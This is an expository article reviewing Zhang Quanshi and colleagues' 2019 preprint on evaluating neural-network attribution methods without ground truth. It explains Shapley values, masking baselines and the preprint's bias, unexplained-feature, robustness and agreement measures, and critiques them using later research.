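# Zhang Quanshi's proposals for evaluating attribution methods without ground truth

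## Why explanations of neural networks are hard to check

An image classifier built on a neural network takes in thousands of pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "bicycle". It computes these scores through millions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell by reading the steps which pixels mattered. An attribution method gives each input variable, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a text, a number for its contribution to the network's output. The numbers for one input form an attribution map, which researchers often draw as a heatmap over the image.

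Different attribution methods give different maps for the same prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied four methods to one prediction by a network that diagnoses diabetes. In one map, the patient's body mass index counts as evidence for the disease, and in another it counts as evidence against it. Deciding which map is correct would require the ground truth, the correct attribution map for that network and input, which is normally unknown for a trained network.

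In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed four measures that don't require ground truth. They measure how far a map's scores are from sampled Shapley values (a standard from game theory, defined below), what share of the network's internal features the map leaves unexplained, how stable the scores are when half the image is removed, and how closely different methods agree. The property being evaluated is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Zhang and colleagues call this "objectiveness".

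### The nine methods

Zhang and colleagues tested nine widely used attribution methods:

- Grad takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, that is, how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly.
- Gradient×Input (GI) multiplies that gradient by the pixel's own value and adds up the results for the three colour channels.
- Guided Backpropagation (GB) computes the gradient with a different rule at the network's ReLU units, the units that turn negative values into zero.
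- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, by fixed rules, until it reaches the pixels.
- DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards through the network, with rules adapted from an older method called DeepLIFT.
- LIME cuts the image into patches of neighbouring pixels (superpixels), hides various combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score.
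- Pert, short for perturbation, trains a mask with values between 0 and 1 that alters the image, and takes the mask values as the importance of the pixels.
- CAM (class activation mapping) combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, using the weights of the final layer. It works only on networks with a particular ending, a global average pooling layer followed by one fully connected layer.
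- Grad-CAM does the same with gradients in place of those weights, and so does not need that ending.

Attribution methods produce different kinds of scores. CAM and Grad-CAM score positions in an internal layer rather than pixels. Pert gives no negative scores, so it cannot show that a pixel counted against a class. These differences determine which measure applies to which method.

### Masking and the Shapley value

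Many attribution methods, and most tests of them, rely on masking, which simulates the absence of some input variables by replacing them with a baseline value. Masking needs a baseline because every input position in a network must hold a number. Zhang and colleagues use the average pixel value over all images.

An average grey may not amount to "no information". Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), members of Zhang's group, later wrote in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that no study had verified that commonly used baseline values represent the absence of information. A partly masked photograph also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to its unfamiliar appearance as well as to the missing pixels.

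Masking makes it possible to treat pixels as players in a cooperative game. Lloyd Shapley had worked out in the early 1950s how to divide the winnings of such a game among its players. Applied to a network, the Shapley value of a pixel is its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which the pixels can be added to a fully masked image. Let Ω be the set of all n pixels, P a set of pixels that does not contain pixel i, and F(P) the network's output when only the pixels in P are visible. Then

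$$A_i^* = \sum_{P \subseteq \Omega \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|P|!\,(n-|P|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(P \cup \{i\}) - F(P)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what pixel i adds once the pixels in P are present. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly those pixels come before i.

Given an image of two pixels, a network might output 0 when both are masked, 2 when only pixel 1 is visible, 1 when only pixel 2 is visible, and 5 when both are visible.

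| Order | Pixel 1 adds | Pixel 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1, then pixel 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Pixel 2, then pixel 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

The 2019 preprint misprints the formula, with |P|! in the denominator where n! belongs. The misprinted version would assign the two pixels 6 and 4, which add up to twice the output. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) gives the correct formula.

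The appeal of the Shapley value lies in its axioms. The preprint lists four:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output for the fully masked one (here 3 + 2 = 5 − 0).
- Symmetry: two pixels that make the same difference in every situation get the same value.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each pixel's value is the sum of its values in the two.
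- Monotonicity: if a pixel adds at least as much in model F as in model G, whatever else is visible, its value in F is at least as high as in G.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the output that satisfies all the axioms, which is a strong reason to take them as the standard if one accepts the axioms. The choice of baseline is still open, and changing it changes the outputs F(P) and therefore the Shapley values. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 players, and the exact value of a single pixel is a sum over 2^1023 sets, so Shapley values for images have to be estimated.

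### Three objections to earlier tests

By 2019 researchers had several ways of testing attribution methods, and Zhang and colleagues objected to them on three grounds.

Zhang and his colleagues mainly object that many tests reward an attribution map for looking right. If a network has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water. A judge who expects to see the boat highlighted will mark that map down and prefer a method that picks out the foreground object whatever the network has learned. In the preprint, they also object to test sets with constructed ground truth, in which researchers add an irrelevant object to an image and expect its pixels to score zero. They argue that such a test assumes the network did not learn to use the object, and penalises a faithful map if it did.

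Rawal and colleagues repeated the complaint about human judgment in 2025. They argued that with images, people often call an explanation good if it selects the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region.

The preprint also objects to tests that need special data. A test that works only on a dataset built for the purpose is of no direct use for checking an attribution map of a network trained on other data.

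The last objection is about the size of the attribution scores. If one pixel's score is twice another's, the first pixel should contribute twice as much to the output, but Zhang and colleagues found no strict mechanism in existing tests to ensure this. Many tests check only the order or sign of the scores. Rawal and colleagues illustrate the problem using a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3 as the reference. Six common agreement measures give the same result for any two explanations that rank the first variable above the second and make both positive. Replacing the weights with 0.99 and 0.01, or with 0.99 and 0.98, doesn't change the result either. Some tests correlate the attribution scores with the change in output when each variable is removed. This is better but still too weak, because adding the same constant to every score changes their ratios without changing the correlation.

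### The case for constructed ground truth

The preprint unfairly cites two papers as examples of constructed tests that merely assume what the network has learned. In one of them, *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes, with every object appearing equally often in every kind of scene, and trained a network to name the scene. They then checked that the network ignored the objects. Its accuracy was 94.0% with the objects and 93.6% without them, and it fell to 9.8%, about chance for ten classes, when only the objects remained on a grey background. These are measurements of the trained network, though they don't prove that every object pixel in every image deserves a score of exactly zero, since 1.7% of the correct predictions became wrong when the objects were removed. One of Yang and Kim's three metrics works without the special dataset, on any network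 whose gradients are accessible. It computes a patch that is clearly visible but hardly changes the output, and checks that the attribution hardly changes either.

Camburu and colleagues are as firm as Zhang and colleagues in rejecting the idea that networks "behave reasonably". They used a network trained on real text to judge sentiment. One part of it selects some of the words, and the other makes the prediction from those words alone. Unselected words could still matter indirectly if the choice of words served as a code. For instance, a network might select only "very" whenever the text contains "very good". To exclude this, they fed the selected words back in by themselves and kept only the texts for which the network selected the same words again. In those texts, the unselected words are guaranteed to contribute nothing, so a method that ranks one of them above a clearly relevant word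 is wrong, regardless of how important the words seem to a human reader. The methods they tested sometimes ranked such a word first. However, the guarantee depends on this unusual architecture, so the preprint's objection about applicability is valid here.

The fullest reply came seven years after the preprint, in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). The paper distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth", the features that determine the label in the data and the features the model uses. It measures the second by intervening on the trained model. The true importance of a component is the output for the full input minus the output with that component removed. This works even if the network has learned the wrong thing, because the procedure records whatever the network uses. The paper's time-series classifier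 was mediocre, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63, but the procedure could still identify what it relied on.

Their framework builds on *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a set of computer-generated birds in 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The training images include birds with parts missing, which largely removes the usual worry that masked images are unfamiliar to the network. One of the metrics also takes the size of the scores into account by measuring the overlap between the method's distribution of importance and the true one. None of the nine methods they tested was consistently faithful. On silhouettes of the birds, the best overlap was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match.

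Even this ground truth involves a convention. Removing one part at a time assumes that the parts act independently, which Hesse and colleagues concede may not be true of the real model. In the two-pixel example, removing pixel 1 from the full image lowers the output by 4, and removing pixel 2 lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 7, although the full output is 5, and their ratio is 4 to 3, whereas the Shapley values give 3 to 2. Whether a method meets the requirement that a doubled score mean a doubled contribution therefore depends on how one chooses to divide the pixels' joint effect between them.

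A constructed test can show the owner of a network trained on real photographs that an attribution method goes wrong where the answer is known. For that reason, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) recommends such tests before anyone deploys a new method. Passing a test is less informative, because a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence of a good result on another. In the 2026 results, the plain gradient reached an overlap of 0.98 on tables with three input variables but only 0.378 on the bird silhouettes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call their benchmark a complement to evaluation in real applications, not a replacement. The first objection in the preprint therefore fails against the better constructed tests, but the second still largely holds, because these tests don't check the map of a particular network on a particular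 photograph.

### The preprint and its experiments

Quanshi Zhang, the corresponding author, leads an explainable AI group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The John Hopcroft Center's *Quanshi Zhang* page lists him as an associate professor there. His three co-authors, Hao Zhang, Jiayi Chen and Haotian Xue, were research interns in his laboratory. The paper seems never to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. The *Quanshi Zhang* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed it only as an arXiv preprint in March 2026, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, also cites it as a preprint.

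*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) took up the problem four months before the preprint. It reviewed the field under three headings: how well an explanation generalises, how faithful it is to the system, and how useful people find it. The preprint groups this review with work that relies on human cognition, but that seems inconsistent with the review, in which Yang and colleagues say that human satisfaction cannot be the sole standard. They also name completeness, or whether an explanation leaves something out, as a neglected topic, and one of the preprint's four measures is intended to assess it.

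Zhang and colleagues used the same set of ten convolutional image classifiers for all four measures. Five of them, LeNet and ResNet-20, -32, -44 and -56, were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The other five, AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, were trained on individual objects cropped from Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset of larger images made mainly for object detection. The number in a ResNet or VGG name is its number of layers. Although Zhang and colleagues require a test to be broadly applicable, they did not try theirs on text or any other kind of data. They report no results for the attribution method LRP on the ResNets, because they knew of no propagation rules for some of the ResNets' structures, and they report results for another method, CAM, only on the ResNets.

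## Measuring bias against sampled Shapley values

The bias metric, M_pixel, measures how far a method's attribution map departs from sampled Shapley values, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the correct map. The Shapley estimates for single pixels are noisy, so the comparison uses averages over large groups of pixels, where much of the noise cancels out.

### How the measure works

The calculation for one image has four steps:

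1. Rank the pixels by the attribution method's scores a_i and take the set S of the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 10%. A second version takes the lowest-ranked pixels.
2. Estimate the Shapley values by sampling. In each sample, add the pixels to a fully masked image in random order and record how much the output changes as each one appears. The average change for pixel i over m samples is the estimate A_i^shap.
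3. Divide each map by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Many methods give only relative scores, and this step removes the unknown scale.
4. Average each map over S and take the absolute difference between the two averages.

The mean of this difference over many images is the bias:

$$M_{\text{pixel}} = \mathbb{E}_I\,\Bigl|\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\Bigl(\frac{A_i^{shap}}{\|A^{shap}\|}-\frac{a_i}{\|a\|}\Bigr)\Bigr|$$

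Lower values of the measure are better. It uses the pixels at the ends of the ranking because a pixel can reach the top either by mattering a lot or by getting too high a score, so overrated pixels tend to be there.

If a single sample has variance σ², an estimate from m samples has variance σ²/m. The average over S is a sum of |S| such estimates, divided by |S|. When the errors are independent, the variances add up, and dividing the sum by |S| divides its variance by |S|²:

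$$\frac{1}{|S|^2}\cdot|S|\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{m}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m|S|}$$

In a CIFAR-10 image, the top 10% of pixels is about 102. With 1,000 samples, the average of their estimated Shapley values is as accurate as the estimate for one pixel would be with 102,000 samples.

This derivation assumes that all pixels have the same variance and that their errors are independent, but neither is exactly true. The effect of a pixel on the object probably varies more than that of a pixel in a corner of the sky. The errors are also linked, because the changes along any ordering add up to the same total, so an overestimate for some pixels means an underestimate for others. On average, this makes the errors in the group averages smaller than the formula gives, though the errors of neighbouring pixels could still have the same sign.

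### Results

Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each CIFAR-10 image and 100 for each Pascal VOC image. They took the top and bottom 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels as S. These are some of the results for the network VGG-16:

| Set S | LRP | GB | GI | Grad | DeepSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.00461 | 0.00563 | 0.00656 | 0.00764 | 0.00768 | 0.00864 |
| Top 50% | 0.00092 | 0.00154 | 0.00176 | 0.00267 | 0.00187 | 0.00387 |
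| Bottom 10% | 0.00288 | 0.00865 | 0.00768 | 0.00869 | 0.00396 | 0.00580 |

LRP had the lowest bias for nine of the ten sets on VGG-16 and VGG-19, and for seven of the ten on AlexNet. On the ResNets, which have no LRP scores, GI and GB were the least biased methods, according to the preprint. Bias values are comparable only between methods on the same network and the same share of pixels. They are several times higher on CIFAR-10 than on VOC, at least partly because a map with a norm of 1 has smaller pixel scores when it has more pixels.

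Zhang and his co-authors cite LRP's lower bias compared with DeepSHAP as evidence that the measure does not favour methods based on Shapley values. On the four networks where both methods have scores, LRP had the lower bias in 38 of the 40 comparisons. The exceptions are AlexNet's bottom 70% (0.00075 for DeepSHAP and 0.00091 for LRP) and bottom 90% (0.00030 and 0.00056).

However, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure favours Shapley values by construction. Apart from sampling noise, a map of true Shapley values would score exactly zero. DeepSHAP's result shows only that its scores were far from the sampled values, either because it approximates Shapley values poorly or because it used a different baseline. Poor approximation is common. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the popular SHAP software with exact Shapley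 values on 3,200 inputs from six small datasets, and the two ranked the features in the same order for only 113 inputs. LRP won on the bias measure, but *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), a later paper from Zhang's group, found that GI and the tested version of LRP fail a condition that the Shapley value meets.

LIME's ranking was erratic. On ResNet-20 it was the least biased method for the top 10% of pixels and the most biased for the top 30%, although its bias barely changed (0.0272 and 0.0271). The other methods' bias fell, with GI's dropping from 0.0396 to 0.0152. A 32 by 32 pixel image has room for only a few of LIME's patches, and Zhang and colleagues explain that because pixels in a patch share a score, it is hard to pick out those with strongly biased scores. LIME therefore compares well at 10%, where the other methods have extreme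 scores, but poorly at 30%, where their averages are lower.

Shapley values can be positive or negative, so Zhang and colleagues did not score Pert, whose mask values are never negative, or CAM, whose published code rescales its scores to the range 0 to 1. They also left out Grad-CAM on the ResNets, where only one fully connected layer follows the layer Grad-CAM explains.

### Cancelling errors and sampling noise

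Averaging removes noise, but it also hides real errors. Suppose an image has four pixels with normalised Shapley values of 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0, and a method gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0. Both maps average 0.7 over the top two pixels, so the bias is zero. Yet both scores are wrong by 0.2, and the method ranks the two pixels in the wrong order.

Using several sets helps only a little. The ten sets come from five cuts through the ranking, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, so together they check the averages of six bands. On a CIFAR-10 picture each band contains between about 100 and 205 pixels, and a method could shuffle its scores within a band without changing its bias. The paper criticises earlier tests for not ensuring that a doubled score means a doubled contribution, and this criticism partly applies to M_pixel, which takes the size of the scores into account only for groups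 of pixels. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel would catch the error in the example but bring back the noise.

Some of the noise remains even in the averages, because it enters through the norm. The preprint doesn't discuss this problem, and the following calculation has no published source. Each noisy estimate has an expected square equal to the true square plus the variance. Over all n pixels,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A^{shap}\|^2=\|A^*\|^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{m}$$

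The norm of the estimated map is therefore too large on average, and dividing by it makes the reference values too small. Averaging over S doesn't help, because the norm is computed over the whole image.

If the noise in a typical pixel were as large as a typical Shapley value, the norm would grow by a factor of about 1.41, and the reference values would shrink by 29%. A method that returned the true Shapley values would then score above zero. If its top 10% averaged 0.050, the reference would average about 0.035, and the bias would be 0.015, twice the gap between GI and DeepSHAP on ResNet-20. The error also favours flat maps, whose top scores are already low.

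The preprint gives no estimate of σ², so the size of the effect in 2019 is hard to judge, though LIME's scores on CIFAR-10 give some indication. A flat map of 1,024 pixels with a norm of 1 has a score of 0.031 at every pixel. LIME's bias on ResNet-20 was between 0.022 and 0.027 for all the top-ranked sets, roughly what a nearly flat map would get if the reference averaged close to zero. An inflated norm would bring the reference's average close to zero, but so would true Shapley values whose positive and negative parts cancel.

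Repeating the sampling would settle the question. For a different comparison, *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) ran each method twice on every data point, with 200 random orderings each time, and used the difference between the runs to estimate the sampling error. Two runs would also make it possible to correct the norm in M_pixel. If their errors are independent, multiplying the two estimates for each pixel and adding up the products gives the true squared norm on average.

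### Can Shapley values stand in for ground truth?

Even with perfect sampling, Shapley values might not be the right reference. Ancona, Oztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, also used sampled Shapley values as approximate ground truth, but they were testing how well several methods approximate Shapley values, so the reference was correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues use sampled values to judge whether a map is faithful to the network, which requires an argument that Shapley values are themselves faithful.

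The review *Unifying VXAI*, which sorts 362 publications into 41 groups of metrics, lists the 2019 paper among those that compare attribution maps with SHAP. It also relays a warning that validating one explanation method by another may pass on shared biases. Masking is one obvious source of shared bias. If a network reacts strongly to grey patches, a method that masks with grey can agree with Shapley values computed with grey, and both can be misleading. The review credits the warning to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), though that paper mainly criticizes the Shapley value itself.

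Kumar and colleagues describe a dilemma about how to fill in absent features. One option is to use values that fit the visible features, which requires a model of how all the features are related. The other is to ignore the visible features, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model has three features and the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third gives an impossible input, but the model's output for it still affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this weakness by using a model that discriminates on real data but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs, so its explanations look fair. The grey masking in M_pixel is an example of the second option.

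Their other main example is a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. A fixed baseline of zero gives the same result. Yet raising the second input by 1 would lift the output to 11, while raising the first by 1 would lift it only to 1.1. A defender can reply that the equal split is right because removing either feature takes away the whole output. The example shows a flaw only if the scores are meant to predict the effect of changes rather than to divide up the output.

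Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, one of the axioms that single out the Shapley value, because the sum of two games has little meaning for most models. This objection is weaker against the preprint because its list includes efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, which Peyton Young proved in 1985 are enough to single out the Shapley value without additivity.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about the concern over predicting changes. It covers every method that is complete (another name for the efficiency axiom) and linear (in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function). Shapley values have both properties. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any score and any behaviour near the input, there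 is a model that has both. Therefore, no test that uses only the score is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly.

An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why. Take the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The output is 2 at x = 1 and 0 on average, so the feature gets a score of 2. Any change to x would lower the output, so the positive score is not a reason to increase x. Completeness makes the score equal the difference between the output and the baseline output, regardless of how the output varies in between.

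The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight real datasets. They checked whether the scores showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. A map could therefore have no bias under M_pixel and still be useless for predicting what a small change to the image would do, though this doesn't make Shapley values wrong as a way to divide the output between the pixels.

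Huang and Marques-Silva object to the division itself. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features, which outputs the second feature if the first is 1 and the third feature if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two values guarantee the output of 0. The third feature is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first feature is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0.

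These figures come from averaging the output over all possible values of the absent features, whereas M_pixel uses a fixed baseline. The problem remains with a fixed baseline, as a smaller example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
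| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1. With averaging, its Shapley value is 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), feature 1 adds 1.5 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so it gets 0.5. Feature 2 adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets 1, twice as much as feature 1.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the same researchers now attribute the flaws solely to the characteristic function, the rule that gives each set of features a value, and not to Shapley's formula. They replace the expected output with a rule based on whether fixing the set guarantees the prediction. In the table above, this gives feature 1 all the credit. The counterexamples are sound, but how much they matter depends on whether one accepts guaranteed predictions as the test of relevance. For a photograph, guaranteeing a prediction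 against every possible change elsewhere might require fixing most of the image, so the test may be too strict to be very useful.

A more recent theorem has less bearing on M_pixel. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. This is because equally good models can rank the features differently. M_pixel evaluates maps for one trained network, so it does not need a ranking that holds for all equally good models.

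### Learning a better baseline

Zhang's group has addressed one of these problems, the choice of baseline. Ren and colleagues (ICLR 2023) give a criterion for choosing baseline values and a way to learn them. They split a network's output into interactions, each the part of the output that appears only when all variables in a given set are present. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the variables in its set.

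A wrong baseline creates interactions that aren't in the model. One of the paper's examples is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) with the input (3, 4), where the output is w. With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the output zero, so the only effect is an interaction of w, and each variable gets a Shapley value of w/2. With baseline values of 1 and 1, the same function splits into a constant of 2w, effects of −4w and −3w for the single variables, and an interaction of 6w. The Shapley values become −w for x_p and 0 for x_q.

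Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one that explains the network with the fewest interactions. Counting all the interactions is impossible for images. Wrong baselines tend to split a large interaction into many small ones, so the method instead adjusts the baseline values to reduce the effects that variables have when few others are visible.

To compare baselines, they masked parts of 20 CIFAR-10 images and measured how much interaction strength remained or newly appeared. The scores are shares of the strength in the original image, after subtracting the level found in white noise. The average-pixel baseline, the kind used in the 2019 preprint, did worst with 0.80. Blurring scored 0.73, a baseline of zero 0.66, filling in values that fit the visible pixels 0.40, and the learned baseline 0.12. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average-pixel baseline scored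 0.30, closer to the learned baseline's 0.22. The CIFAR-10 half of the 2019 bias scores therefore relies on a baseline that the same laboratory later found to be the worst of five for that dataset.

This comparison favours the learned baseline somewhat, because the method trains it to reduce interactions, which the test then counts. Tests with known answers are more independent. On artificial functions made of sums, differences and products, the learned baseline gave correct Shapley values for all variables, against 72.6% for the average baseline and 82.9% for the zero baseline. On a decision tree built for MNIST, the advantage was smaller, at 96.8% against 92.9% for the average baseline. Even in these tests, the correct answers rest on the assumption that an interaction belongs equally to all its members. Kumar and colleagues criticise this equal split in their multiplication example, so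 a better baseline does not answer their objection.

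## Unexplained features, robustness to masking and agreement between methods

The remaining three measures in the 2019 preprint assess how much of what the network extracted from the image an attribution map fails to explain, how much the map changes when half the image is masked, and how much it disagrees with the maps of other methods. A map with little bias can still do poorly on any of these measures. None of them uses Shapley values as a reference.

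### Unexplained features

M_feature tests whether the pixels that a map scores lowest really are unimportant to the network. The procedure for one image is:

1. Rank the pixels by the absolute values of their scores, and take pixels from the bottom of the ranking until they hold 5% of the map's total.
2. Replace these pixels with the average pixel value. On average, this masks about 30% of the image.
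3. Run the original and the masked image through the network, and record the output of the last convolutional layer for each. These outputs, f_I and f̃_I, are long lists of numbers (features) from which the final layers work out the class.

Some networks produce larger numbers than others, so the distance between the two outputs means little by itself. Zhang and colleagues divide it by the typical distance between an image's features and f̄, the average features of all images:

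$$M_{\text{feature}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\,\|\tilde f_I-f_I\|}{\mathbb{E}_I\,\|f_I-\bar f\|}$$

A value of 0 means that masking did not change the features. The value would be 1 if masking turned the features of every image into f̄, removing everything that distinguishes one image from another. Two unrelated images are about 1.41 apart on this scale.

Lower values are better, and most of the results are poor. Of the 64 values that the preprint reports, 44 are above 1. Taken literally, a value above 1 means that masking pixels with only 5% of the attribution does more damage than erasing everything specific to the image. On VGG-16, LIME scores 0.98 and LRP, which has the lowest bias there, scores 1.26. Zhang and colleagues concede that the values are much larger than they expected. They explain that some maps are noisy, so the low-scored pixels are scattered almost evenly over the image and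 masking them destroys the context.

This explanation points to the measure's main weakness, which is that a score may reflect how grainy a map is rather than how complete it is. Grey specks scattered over a dog can disrupt the edges and textures that the network detects, even if no single speck covers anything important. LIME scores whole patches, so its masks leave large areas intact, and it has the lowest M_feature on nine of the ten networks. Its maps could be more complete, or only less grainy. Masking the same number of pixels at random positions would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the preprint has no such control. The omission matters because Rawal and colleagues found that two other measures based on altering the input ranked randomly generated explanations particularly highly.

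The amount of masking also depends on the map. If every pixel had the same score, the procedure would mask only 5% of them, so an uninformative map might do well. A sharply focused map could lose more than half its pixels. The preprint gives only the overall average of 30%, not the share for each method.

M_feature can also penalise a faithful map, because an attribution map explains the score of one class, whereas the features in the last convolutional layer are used for all classes. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, a faithful map for "dog" might give the sofa almost no attribution. Masking the sofa would still change the features that the network uses to recognise sofas, which would worsen the map's M_feature score.

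Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions hardly depend on the 5% threshold. At 10%, the order of the seven methods on VGG-16 is the same, but the best method changes on three of the five Pascal VOC networks, from LIME to Grad on VGG-19, from LIME to GB on ResNet-50, and from Grad to GB on ResNet-101. Their conclusion that GB explains more features than most methods holds only for CIFAR-10. On all five VOC networks, GB scores worse than the plain gradient at the 5% threshold.

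### Retraining on masked images

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to address the problem that masked images are unfamiliar to the network. ROAR removes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every image in the dataset, then retrains the network on the altered images. A large drop in accuracy counts as a sign of a good attribution method. Because the network has been trained on masked images, the drop should not come from their unfamiliarity. Many popular methods did no better than random scores under ROAR.

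Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this result largely to negative attribution scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain, and these can still show the object. For example, a network might give raw scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf", which softmax converts to a 73% probability of "dog". If a patch of fur then adds 1 to the dog score and 2 to the wolf score, the two scores become equal and the probability of "dog" falls to 50%. The fur therefore gets a negative attribution for "dog" although it is evidence of a dog, and a retrained network can learn to recognise dogs by it.

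Their alternative keeps the highest-scored pixels instead of removing them, and adjusts only the network's final classification layer to the masked images. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. A second test removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The area between the two accuracy curves measures how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, and is near zero for random scores. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the plain gradient got −1.4 and Integrated Gradients got 20.0. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients got 21.5 with ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with SwinT.

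Cai and colleagues support their scheme by noting that it usually ranks Integrated Gradients above the plain gradient, as theory predicts. This reasoning is partly circular, because such a test is meant to show whether the method favoured by theory works. Their argument about negative scores is stronger because it doesn't depend on which method ranks higher.

M_feature avoids the problem with signs because it ranks pixels by absolute value. It still has the problem of unfamiliar images, and adjusting the final layer would not help, because M_feature is computed from the features before they reach that layer. The fix would be to measure how accurately a readjusted final layer can still predict the class, instead of measuring the distance between features. Masking can change the features a lot without removing the information needed to recognise a dog.

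### Robustness to masking

M_non-robust masks the left, right, top and bottom half of each image in turn. Each time, the attribution method produces a new map â for the same class as before, and the measure compares the new scores of V, the set of pixels that are still visible, with their scores in the original map a:

$$M_{\text{non-robust}}=\mathbb{E}_I\,\frac{\|\hat a_V-a_V\|}{\|a\|}$$

A value of 0 means that the visible pixels kept exactly the same scores. On VGG-16, GB has the lowest value, 0.239, followed by Grad-CAM with 0.308. LIME has by far the highest, 3.597. GB has the lowest value on nine of the ten networks and is within 0.001 of the lowest on LeNet. LIME has the highest value on all ten. DeepSHAP has no results for this measure.

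Zhang and colleagues explain LIME's result by noting that masking half the image changes how LIME divides the rest into patches. This may be only part of the reason. A change 3.6 times the size of the original map requires the new scores to be, on average, at least 2.6 times as large overall as the old ones. The formula divides by the size of the original map but does not rescale the new one, so a method whose scores grow after masking does badly even if their pattern stays the same.

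More seriously, a faithful map should often change when pixels are masked. In the earlier two-pixel example of Shapley values, pixel 1 has a value of 3 and pixel 2 a value of 2. With pixel 2 masked, pixel 1 adds only 2 to the output, because the two pixels' joint effect is gone. The exact Shapley values therefore have a non-robustness of 1/√13, or about 0.28. A method that gave every pixel the same score, whatever the network or the image, would get a perfect 0. Zhang and colleagues accept that masking affects attributions "to some extent", but the measure cannot subtract the change that ought to occur.

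A 2018 result casts doubt on the good scores of guided backpropagation (GB). Weili Nie and colleagues proved that, for a simple convolutional network with random weights, GB partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's decision. GB discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and what remains resembles a drawing of the image's edges. Greying out the left half of a photograph leaves the edges in the right half unchanged, so a method that mainly draws edges will look robust to masking.

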